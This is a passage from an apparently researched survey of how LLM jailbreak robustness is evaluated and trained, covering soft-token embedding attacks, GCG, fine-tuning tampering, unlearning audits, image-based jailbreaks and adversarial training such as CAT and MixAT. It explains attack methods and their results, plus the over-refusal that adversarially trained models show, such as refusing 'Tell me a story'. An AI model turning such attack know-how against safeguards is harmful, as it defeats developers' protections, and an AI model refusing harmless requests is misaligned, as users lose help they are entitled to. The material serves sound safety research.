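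Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, draws on such results in the 2025 talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* to argue that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could form the basis of a safety case even for a model whose weights stay private. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer has the weights and can run the test, even if no outside attacker could. Casper adds that the best available defences resist only dozens of training examples, so few models would pass.

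Passing such a test could still be misleading. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveyed 15 recent defences against malicious fine-tuning and found that their developers had mostly tested them on fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. The defences shared the weakness of obscuring or misdirecting the path that fine-tuning follows, much as gradient masking does for attacks on inputs. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing resistance to tampering, therefore searches for good attack settings separately for each combination of attack and model.

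An attack can also fail simply because the defense has damaged the model, so a robustness test has to check whether the model still works. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the unlearning method TAR withstood eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, meaning that each raised accuracy by no more than ten percentage points. But TAR had also lowered the model's conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model's answers were often barely fluent.

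### Predicting an expensive attack from a cheap one

A test that gives no upper bound may still predict how well a model would withstand stronger attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) measured how well tests that need little compute predict this on 33 open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters.

The first step was to build a compute-intensive reference attack from six methods, including GCG, human-written templates, and a language model that rewrites requests. Together, the six methods produced 727 candidate prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on a request if at least one prompt drew an answer that two judges agreed was harmful. The process took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on a data-centre GPU.

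The researchers then tried to predict the reference results from three faster tests. An embedding attack took about five seconds per request. The other two, at about a second each, were prefilling, which writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, and plain prompting, which sends the harmful request unchanged and checks a single answer.

They used two kinds of correlation. A linear correlation is high if a straight line fits the two sets of success rates. A rank correlation is high if both tests put the models in the same order, whatever the spacing. For the two better tests, plain prompting and the embedding attack, the best values were 0.87 for the linear correlation and 0.94 for the rank correlation. The results varied by setting:

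| Setting | Best linear fit | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of Llama-3 8B | Embedding attack or prefilling | Plain prompting, sometimes tied |
| Models from six families | Embedding attack or prefilling | Plain prompting |
| Llama-3 8B during circuit-breaker training | Roughly linear for all three | Plain prompting |
| Fewer than 50 requests | Embedding attack or prefilling | Embedding attack |
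| 50 requests or more | Embedding attack or prefilling | Plain prompting |

Plain prompting ranked models surprisingly well. Across the six families, its rank correlation with the reference attack was 0.94, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the other two tests. Its Kendall's tau, a second measure of rank agreement, was 0.83. Ignoring ties, this means plain prompting and the reference attack agreed on which of two models was more robust in about 92% of pairs. The other two tests agreed with the reference attack in 80% to 87% of pairs.

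Plain prompting needs many requests to tell robust models apart, because it rarely succeeds on them. If a model complies with 1% of unmodified requests, a test with 20 requests has an 82% chance of finding no successes, so most robust models would tie at zero. With 300 requests, that chance is 5%. Beyer and colleagues expect the required number to grow as models become more robust, which would favour the embedding attack.

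The reference attack is not the true worst case either. It consisted of six automated methods with recommended settings, and human testers or agent-tuned attacks might have found more. The same judges also scored all the tests, so a model whose harmless answers were often scored as harmful would look vulnerable on every measure, which would raise the correlations without any real agreement about robustness.

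### Why a good predictor need not be a bound

A bound has to hold for every model separately, while a correlation describes a pattern across models. In this invented example, Test P is a perfect predictor and Test Q always gives a valid upper bound:

| Model | Best token attack | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1% | 95% |
| B | 60% | 2% | 97% |
| C | 90% | 3% | 94% |

Test P's result is far below the best token attack's success rate for all three models, though multiplying it by 30 gives that rate exactly. Test Q's result is never below the rate, but it ranks the most vulnerable model as the most robust.

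In real tests too, the attacks that ranked models best were not the strongest. Plain prompting gave the best ranking, though it usually succeeded less than 5% of the time unless the reference attack broke a model almost completely. In Che and colleagues' experiment, pruning had the highest correlation with input attacks but was only 0.17 times as strong. Fine-tuning on biology papers was stronger than the best input attack on nearly every model, but its correlation was slightly negative. It restored most of the knowledge in nearly all the models, including those that resisted prompts well, so it couldn't distinguish those models from the rest. The embedding attack did moderately well on both strength and correlation but was not the best on either.

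An evaluator can estimate a model's token-attack results from its embedding-attack results by fitting a line to models that have undergone both tests. Such an estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a bound can only be too high. This hardly matters to a developer choosing the most promising of ten training checkpoints, who needs only their order. Schwinn and colleagues likewise see attacks on internal vectors mainly as a development tool.

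A fitted line is riskier for judging a new defence, which may change the relation between the two tests. Che and colleagues examined this by fitting the prediction without any models from one unlearning method, then testing it on those models. Allowing tampering attacks among the four predictors raised the prediction's correlation with the strongest input attack from 0.77 to 0.83. The prediction therefore carried over reasonably well to unfamiliar unlearning methods, but it didn't carry over to a different task. For most tampering attacks, including the embedding attack, success on WMDP-Bio was only weakly informative about results on the UK AI Security Institute's own biology evaluation.

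## The objection that embedding attacks are too strong

Embedding attacks can be too weak or too narrow to bound what token attacks can do. Critics also object, for three reasons, that these attacks are so strong that their success means little. Real attackers often can't feed vectors to a model. The attack can break nearly every model, so its success rate can't rank them. And soft tokens can make a model output an answer that isn't stored in its weights, even though the test is meant to show what is stored there.

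### Recovering facts a model never learned

The complaint about inserted answers comes from research on unlearning. To check whether a model has really forgotten a fact, an evaluator can attack the model and see whether the fact comes back. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether soft tokens can do this reliably.

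Chen and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model published before TOFU can't know the answers. They compared ordinary chat models that had never seen the facts, the same models after training on them, and versions of the trained models that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they appended soft tokens and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce the correct answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. The score was the average number of soft tokens needed.

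| Model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The models that had never seen the facts were not much harder to attack, though they should have been if the attack were drawing facts out of the models. No two versions of the same model differed significantly. Scores varied widely between questions, with standard deviations above 3, so the test could have missed a small difference, but an audit needs a large difference between a model that knows a fact and one that never did. With 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough to produce every answer.

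An audit like this can still give the right result by accident. Chen and colleagues also attacked a public version of Llama-2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. In the chat format, rewording the questions was enough to recover everything the model was supposed to have forgotten. The unlearning had failed, but soft tokens would have recovered the answers even if it had worked.

Random strings rule out prior knowledge almost completely. Chen and colleagues drew characters uniformly from the 94 visible ones on a standard keyboard and gave the model only soft tokens as input. One soft token was enough to force strings of 150 characters, and ten forced more than 400, although some runs needed restarts. They compare the attack to prompt tuning, which trains a model by adjusting only vectors at its input. On this view, the attacker is training the model to give a single answer, so it is unsurprising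 that the model gives it.

### How much a soft token can carry

A counting argument shows how far soft tokens exceed text. Under greedy decoding, the same input always produces the same output, so an attacker can't force more different outputs than there are inputs to choose from. Measured in bits, the quantities are

$$\underbrace{150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983}_{\text{random string}} \qquad \underbrace{20 \times \log_2 128{,}256 \approx 340}_{\text{20-token suffix}} \qquad \underbrace{4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536}_{\text{one soft token}}$$

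Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, stored here with 16 bits each. There are about 10<sup>296</sup> possible strings of 150 characters but only about 10<sup>102</sup> suffixes of 20 tokens. With the rest of the prompt fixed, suffixes of this length can produce at most one in 10<sup>194</sup> of those strings, however good the search. An attacker would need suffixes of at least 58 tokens to be able to produce every string, whereas one soft token has enough bits to encode 66 such strings.

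An embedding attack could therefore succeed on every string in a test while a 20-token attack is almost certain to fail on all of them. The set argument still holds, because 100% is a valid upper bound on a rate near zero, but the bound is too loose to be useful.

The figure of 65,536 bits is an upper limit, since a model may treat many slightly different vectors alike. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that capacity is usable. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text, froze the model's weights, and optimised the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the model reproduce the text. In theory, one vector could encode 3,862 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. The model reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy, and up to 792 tokens when the text was random words. They estimated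 that the vector supplied between 4,500 and 4,900 bits, which is about 7% of the upper limit but more than 13 times what a 20-token suffix can carry.

Kuratov and colleagues also tried fan fiction published too late to be in the model's training data. The model reproduced passages just as long as those from old books that may have been in that data. As in the TOFU experiment, it made little difference whether the model had been trained on the text.

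Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how an attacker's control grows with the number of vectors. The attack changes vectors just after the embedding layer to force a random sequence of tokens. The longest sequence it can force half the time is roughly

$$t_{\max} = \kappa \, \frac{f\,a}{n}$$

where $a$ is the number of vectors under attack, $f$ is the share of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of prompts that one attack has to serve, each with its own target. The constant $\kappa$ was about 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and 128 for one with 1.4 billion. On the smaller model, an attacker who could only swap tokens needed about eight of them to force a single output token. One vector therefore controlled about 200 times as much output as one token.

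Token swaps were more efficient per bit of input, needing about eight bits to control one bit of output, compared with 22 for the vectors. Embedding attacks are stronger because they control much more input. Fort used a simple greedy search for the tokens, so a better search might narrow the gap in output controlled per token.

### Targets that don't contain the answer

Most embedding jailbreaks don't insert the answer, because the attacker optimises the soft tokens only to make the model open with a short agreement to the request. The soft tokens have room for a complete answer, but the attacker never supplies one and the loss doesn't reward encoding it. Any correct details the model goes on to give come from its weights. The objection that the attack inserts the answer applies mainly to tests where the target string contains what the evaluator is looking for.

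Unlearning tests can also avoid inserting the answer. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked unlearned models in 2024, they used the target "Sure, the answer is" for TOFU. For 55 questions about Harry Potter, they checked by hand that the targets didn't reveal the answers. The attacks recovered more information than direct questions did. Chen and colleagues based their audit on this kind of attack but used the answer itself as the target, so their results don't show that the original attack inserts answers.

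Even with a neutral target, a model can guess the answer by luck. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as recovered if it appeared in any of many responses, and they found that repeated sampling at a well-chosen temperature could also be a strong attack. An evaluator could measure how much guessing contributes by running the same attack on a model that never learned the facts.

### Universal attacks on unseen questions

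Che and colleagues relied on universal attacks to rule out forced answers. Fort's formula supports this idea, since the control over each prompt is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. But sharing one attack among many prompts isn't enough. With $\kappa = 128$, 20 soft tokens shared among 64 questions could still dictate 40 tokens after each question, and a multiple-choice answer takes only one letter. This is a rough extrapolation, because Fort tested at most eight prompts at once. The protection comes from testing on held-out questions, because their answers weren't available to the optimisation and so can't be encoded in the attack.

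Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, doubt that even this is enough. They examined a published variant of the GCG attack that optimised one 100-token prefix on fewer than ten questions. The prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a biology test of just under 1,300 questions. Specifying that many correct answers, at two bits each, takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The prefix could therefore have contained the answers.

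An attack with enough capacity to hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The answers to ten four-option questions contain only 20 bits of information in total. The optimiser could have obtained other answers from the unlearned model, but that would mean the model hadn't forgotten them. The other possible source is the original model, which could answer the questions, because this attack also pulls the unlearned model's internal states towards those of the original.

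Feng and colleagues tried to demonstrate insertion directly. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix carried knowledge of the test, but it could also have helped the original model to use biology it had already learned, or to answer in the right format. Optimising a second prefix on the original model with the same seven questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

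Two other results from Feng and colleagues are more worrying for universal attacks. With one optimised prefix, accuracy was 53.9% when they took the model's most probable letter as its answer, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. They also trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and it improved on questions about others it had never encountered, so it must have learned regularities in how the questions were written. A universal embedding attack could exploit such regularities too, and so raise accuracy on unseen questions by making the model better at taking the test, even though it can't have stored the answers.

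Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may insert. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar idea to define memorisation. It counts a training text as memorised only if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model produce it exactly. To find short prompts, the researchers run GCG repeatedly, removing a token from the prompt after each success and adding five after each failure. For texts posted online after the model's training period, the search found no prompt shorter than the text.

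A strict version of this rule would disqualify soft tokens. Measured in bits, one soft token for Llama-3 is longer than any text of up to 3,862 tokens, so none of the recovered TOFU answers would count as evidence of memory. The rule would be looser if it used the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured, but a vector would still be longer than most short answers. The underlying problem extends beyond soft tokens, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still describes evaluating unlearning in language models as "fundamentally difficult".

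### Saturation and weaker versions of the attack

The revised attack by Schwinn and Geisler had a 100% success rate both with and without circuit breakers, so it can't show whether circuit breakers helped. GCG's success rate did differ between defended and undefended models.

GCG's result was not necessarily more accurate than the embedding attack's. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% success against circuit breakers with ordinary text. The benchmarks differ, but in this case the embedding attack was a better indicator of what text could do. If every model fails a test, that may be because every model is vulnerable.

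Embedding attacks don't always saturate. In the comparison by Beyer and colleagues, the embedding attacks' results varied enough between models to track those of a much longer attack. When an attack saturates, an evaluator can try to weaken it by limiting how far it may move the embeddings, as Che and colleagues did.

Such a limit removes the extra capacity only if it is extremely tight. Even if each of a soft token's 4,096 numbers could take only two nearby values, the attacker could still choose 4,096 bits, 12 times as many as in a 20-token suffix, though the model would probably respond to only some of them.

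Fort's formula also suggests that, to weaken the attack on the 70-million-parameter model to about the strength of token swaps, an evaluator would have to let it change only about 0.5% of the numbers in each vector, or two or three out of 512. Fort's experiments tested no fraction smaller than one eighth. An attack this limited could hardly ever turn one token's embedding into another's, because that normally means changing nearly all the numbers. Like an attack with a tight distance limit, it would no longer include token attacks as special cases. It may be useful for comparing models, but the argument for an upper bound would no longer apply.

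Another option is to leave the attack unrestricted and report how much effort it needs. Suppose two models fail on every request after 200 steps, but after ten steps one has failed on 90% and the other on 15%. Reporting only the final success rate would miss this difference.

The available results on effort are not encouraging. Chen and colleagues measured effort by counting soft tokens and couldn't tell models that knew the facts from models that didn't. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding jailbreaks took little more than a second on average, with or without circuit breakers. Effort also depends on the attack's settings, as the circuit-breaker evaluation showed. A model can seem hard to break just because the settings don't suit it, so an evaluator comparing effort would have to tune the attack separately for each model.

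### What different attackers can reach

Whether an embedding attack is realistic depends on how people can reach the model. Someone using a chatbot through a website or a text interface can send only text. For proprietary models, Schwinn and Geisler themselves call embedding attacks "unrealistically strong". A developer who breaks such a model with soft tokens has reason to worry about its internals, but would still need to find text with the same effect to show that a user could break it.

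Attackers can also gain access beyond text, since some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and weights can leak. Fort also points to systems that look up documents and insert them as vectors instead of text. Whoever controls the lookup can choose the vectors directly.

If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run an embedding attack, so the objection that the attack is unrealistic no longer applies. The attack may instead be too weak a test, because the same people can fine-tune the model. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. It restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on the biology test for every unlearning method that left the model usable. A model that resisted soft tokens but not fine-tuning would offer little protection. Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly didn't use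 attacks on weights or internal vectors in its safety tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### Images as a nearly continuous input

Outsiders can mount something close to an embedding attack on models that accept images. In a typical vision-language model, an encoder converts the image into vectors, which the language model processes together with the text. A user can't choose these vectors freely but can adjust the pixels in fine steps. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values with 256 levels each, or about 1.2 million bits. If no value may change by more than 4/255, each can still take up to nine levels, which leaves about 477,000 bits. The encoder discards much of this detail, but the attacker starts with more than a thousand times as many bits as a 20-token suffix provides.

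Recent attacks exploit this. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) concerns attacks that make a vision-language model perceive content of the attacker's choice while staying within a limit of 4/255, half the limit commonly used for CIFAR-10. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) adds the squared difference from the original image to the attack's loss and reports harmful outputs from changes that people can't see. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) saves memory and time by computing gradients only through the image encoder, and it still works on several models. If a hosted model used a publicly available encoder, an outsider might be able to prepare such an attack without access to the language model.

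An attacker who can't get gradients from a hosted model can optimise an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the hosted one. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report that earlier attacks transferred poorly because their patterns were too specific to one model. Their own attack, which varies the image during optimisation and rewards outputs with the right meaning instead of one exact wording, transferred better.

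The attacker can also estimate gradients from the model's responses to slightly different pictures. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports a success rate of 83.0% with this method on InstructBLIP, an open model, and 64.18% when the same pictures were used on MiniGPT-4, another open model. These results show that an attack can work without access to the model's gradients, but hosted models may be harder targets because a service may not reveal the output probabilities that help estimate them.

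In a model that accepts images, the encoder turns every picture into a set of vectors, so an embedding attack at the picture's positions covers every image attack. It can also use vectors that no picture produces, which makes it stronger than a real user. A developer can test these models more directly by running PGD on the pixels, with gradients passing through both the encoder and the language model, so that every input tested is a picture a user could upload.

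## Training on embedding attacks and testing on token attacks

Image researchers also use PGD to train classifiers, as Mądry and colleagues did. Researchers can train language models on embedding attacks in the same way, and testing those models on token attacks helps show how the two kinds of attack are related. If a model trained only on embedding attacks also resists GCG, the two attacks probably exploit some of the same weaknesses. Where GCG still succeeds, it may have found inputs that the training didn't cover.

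### The training loop

For images, adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner step finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The two steps alternate throughout training.

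Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted this loop to chatbots. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer and a refusal. The inner step moves the embeddings of the request to make the harmful answer more likely, but no token's embedding may move further than $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i} \; \log f_\theta\left(y_{\text{harmful}} \mid E(x) + \delta\right)$$

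The outer step then changes the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}} \mid E(x) + \delta^*) - \log f_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid E(x) + \delta^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely under attack, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, because otherwise it could do well by refusing everything.

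The inner step has to run repeatedly because attacks on earlier weights go out of date. *MixAT* (2025) reports that, on Llama-3 8B, generating all the attacks in advance on the original model raised the share of requests with at least one successful attack after training from 25% to 52.5%.

This repetition makes GCG too slow for the inner step. R2D2, the model trained against GCG, was trained on 32 harmful requests in each of 2,000 weight updates, and a complete GCG run for every request would take about 16 billion passes through the model in total. R2D2's developers saved the suffixes and ran only five GCG steps at a time, which still took 2,570 passes per attack. The embedding attack in continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method used by Xhonneux and colleagues, takes 20. On the same GPU, one weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, although R2D2's batches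 were four times as large.

Training on token attacks takes less compute when the suffixes are shorter. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models on 20-token GCG suffixes. This reduced the success of suffixes with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment, but the training still needed a GCG search for every example.

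### How much robustness transfers to GCG

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on 40 HarmBench requests with two attacks, GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. They also asked 40 harmless questions and scored the models' conversation out of 10. Each cell gives the result before and after training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless questions answered | Conversation score |
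|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

GCG's success rate fell sharply on all four models. The perturbations were essential to this drop. Training with CAPO, a variant that replaces the loss above with one that compares the refusal and the harmful answer, changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points when the perturbations were left out.

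The training attack can't have covered GCG's inputs directly. On the seven-billion-parameter models, $\varepsilon$ was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding, which is normally far too small to turn one token into another. The attack also added no tokens, whereas GCG adds a suffix. The models must have learned something more general, perhaps to keep refusing when their input vectors are slightly unusual.

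Training also makes harmful answers less likely, including the kind of opening that GCG uses as its target. Part of the drop might therefore occur because GCG's target is harder to reach, even if other harmful answers are still available. Running the REINFORCE version of GCG, which has no fixed target, on these models would help settle this.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses that embedding attacks and GCG reached on versions of Gemma. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test would give for only four models, so the correlation is weak evidence that the loss under one attack predicts the loss under the other.

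Embedding attacks with no distance limit still drove the loss to zero on every trained model. The gradients therefore remained useful, so ordinary gradient masking doesn't explain the robustness. But testing only with unrestricted embedding attacks would not have shown the improvement that was obvious under GCG.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD during training to perturb the model's internal vectors at several layers after the embedding layer, with a separate distance limit for each layer. Combining this latent adversarial training (LAT) with embedding attacks reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-3 8B from 19.7% to 0.9%. Ordinary refusal training reduced it to 3.9%, so the perturbations account for only a small part of the drop.

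### Paraphrases and other natural prompts

PAIR's results on Mistral and Phi-3 suggest that embedding training protects less well against rewording. *MixAT* tests this by comparing models trained on paraphrases, on embedding attacks, or on both. Its combined method first rewrites a request persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version:

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \left\{ E(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \text{ is a paraphrase of } x, \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \right\}$$

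Half of the training batches use these paraphrases and half use the original requests. The next table gives results for 40 HarmBench requests. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of seven methods succeeded. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These come from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that overcautious models tend to refuse.

| Model | Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest answered |
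|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| | Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% | 94% |
| | Embeddings (CAT) | 25% | 55% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| | Both (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74% |
| | Both, plus GCG | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | None | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% | 98% |
| | Paraphrases | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
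| | Embeddings (CAT) | 30% | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | Both (MixAT) | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% | 40% |
| | Both, plus GCG | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 47.6% |

On Llama-3, training on embedding attacks stopped most GCG attacks but not PAIR, while training on paraphrases did the reverse. Embedding attacks therefore seem to overlap more with GCG than with rewording in the weaknesses they exploit, even though GCG and rewording both produce real tokens.

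MixAT's training on paraphrases and small embedding changes only partly protects models against GCG. Of the attacks listed, GCG was the most successful against both MixAT models. Adding GCG suffixes to 10% of the training examples reduced its success rate to 2.5%, so the models could evidently learn to resist these suffixes, but it also made training take about eight times as long.

Some of the remaining GCG successes may come from inside the distance limit, because training may not remove every failure there. An evaluator could check by running the limited embedding attack on the requests that GCG still breaks. If the embedding attack fails, GCG has found weaknesses that the limited attack doesn't reach.

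Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, draw a related distinction between training that misses the worst perturbation near a known request and training that misses whole kinds of request. To find the missing kinds, they give a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, and have it write the prompt.

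On Llama-3 8B, these natural-looking prompts succeeded on 88% of requests after CAT, 94% after LAT and 77% after MixAT with GCG examples. GCG succeeded on 4% after CAT. Hu and colleagues trained with no distance limit, only a fixed number of attack steps, so allowing larger perturbations didn't protect against these prompts either. When they trained on perturbed versions of the diffusion-written prompts, the success rate fell to 32%, partly because the test used the same kind of prompt as the training.

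### A theory based on linear transformers

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) try to explain why embedding training helps against attacks on the input. They study a one-layer transformer with linear attention that learns regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x_q$ whose value the model has to predict. The examples satisfy $y_i = w^\top x_i$, where $w$ differs between prompts. An embedding matrix $W^E$ first converts each input into a vector.

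During training, an attacker can move the embedding of each example by up to $\varepsilon$. In the test, the attacker instead moves the last $M$ raw inputs by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this second attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If they stay fixed and the smallest is 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it from 0 to 2 divides the term by 17.

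A lower bound on the error would guarantee that some error remains, but this is an upper bound, so it can fall without the actual error falling. The formula for the trained model's prediction shows what else a large radius does. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and a long prompt, it reduces to

$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2} \, w x_q$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the prediction is correct at $\varepsilon = 0$, half the correct value at $\varepsilon = 1$ and a tenth of it at $\varepsilon = 3$. The attacker's influence shrinks by the same factor. The model becomes harder to manipulate because it responds less to its prompt, which also makes it less useful.

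The theory's setting also differs greatly from token attacks on chatbots. Its raw inputs are real numbers that the attacker can move slightly, so the test attack is continuous too. Because the embedding is linear, a large enough $\varepsilon$ covers every change the test attacker can make. In a real model, swapping one token for another usually moves an embedding much further than the training limit allows, so the result does not explain robustness to token swaps. The proof also assumes a special starting point for the weights and replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound, and nothing in it corresponds to a refusal. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) nevertheless cites the analysis to justify using continuous perturbations on language models.

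Fu and Wang keep the radius $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 throughout, so their experiments don't test the prediction about it. Xhonneux and colleagues vary it, but they associate a larger radius with more robustness and less usefulness in their main text and describe the opposite in their appendix.

Robustness transferred unevenly in the experiments. After CAT, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral but only from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama-2. The success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, hardly changed on Llama-2, going from 18.2% to 17.2%.

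The theory also suggests that an embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values. Fu and Wang added a penalty for variation among these values, and GCG's success rate on Llama-2 fell to 15.6%. On Vicuna, the success rate was higher than with CAT (16.4% versus 12.6%), but the answers were much better. These results don't show the effect of the penalty alone, because the new method also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

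### Giving difficult examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all training examples, so a few requests that remain easy to attack have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with

$$\tau \log \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau} \right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Each example's influence on training is proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the third gets 79% of the weight at $\tau = 1$ and 38% at $\tau = 10$. The method, WARDEN, either learns $\tau$ along with the model's weights or recalculates it at every step. It doesn't change the embedding attack.

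The results cover 40 HarmBench requests and the 40 harmless questions used in the 2024 experiments. Each cell gives the figure first without WARDEN and then with it.

| Model and training | How WARDEN sets $\tau$ | GCG | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAT | Recalculated | 32.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 55% → 27.5% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 22.5% → 5% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
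| Llama-3 8B, CAT | Recalculated | 22.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3 8B, CAT | Learned | 22.5% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3 8B, MixAT | Learned | 12.5% → 5% | 90% → 100% |

Since the attack is unchanged, these drops suggest that some of GCG's remaining success came from incomplete training on the embedding attacks, not from a lack of coverage. But two of the largest improvements came with many more refusals of harmless questions.

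Small differences in the table mean little, because results for the same attack and model vary between papers. GCG succeeded on two of 40 requests (5%) to the released CAT version of Zephyr in *MixAT*'s tests and on six of 40 (15%) in those by Zhang and colleagues. PAIR's results varied even more. Xhonneux and colleagues reported success rates of 60% against R2D2 and 10% against their own version of Zephyr, while *MixAT* reported 7.5% and 42.5%.

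### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is the main drawback of this training, and common ability tests can miss it. CAT lowered Llama-3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, only from 60.8% to 58.0%, but it cut the share of XSTest requests the model answered from 98% to 48.4%. Evaluators usually run MMLU without chat formatting, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that adversarially trained models refuse much more often with it. In chat format, their version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions and R2D2 refused 308, while the original model refused none.

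Some refusals depended on superficial wording. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user added "Could you please". Harmful requests in training data are often blunt commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse that style as well as the harmful content.

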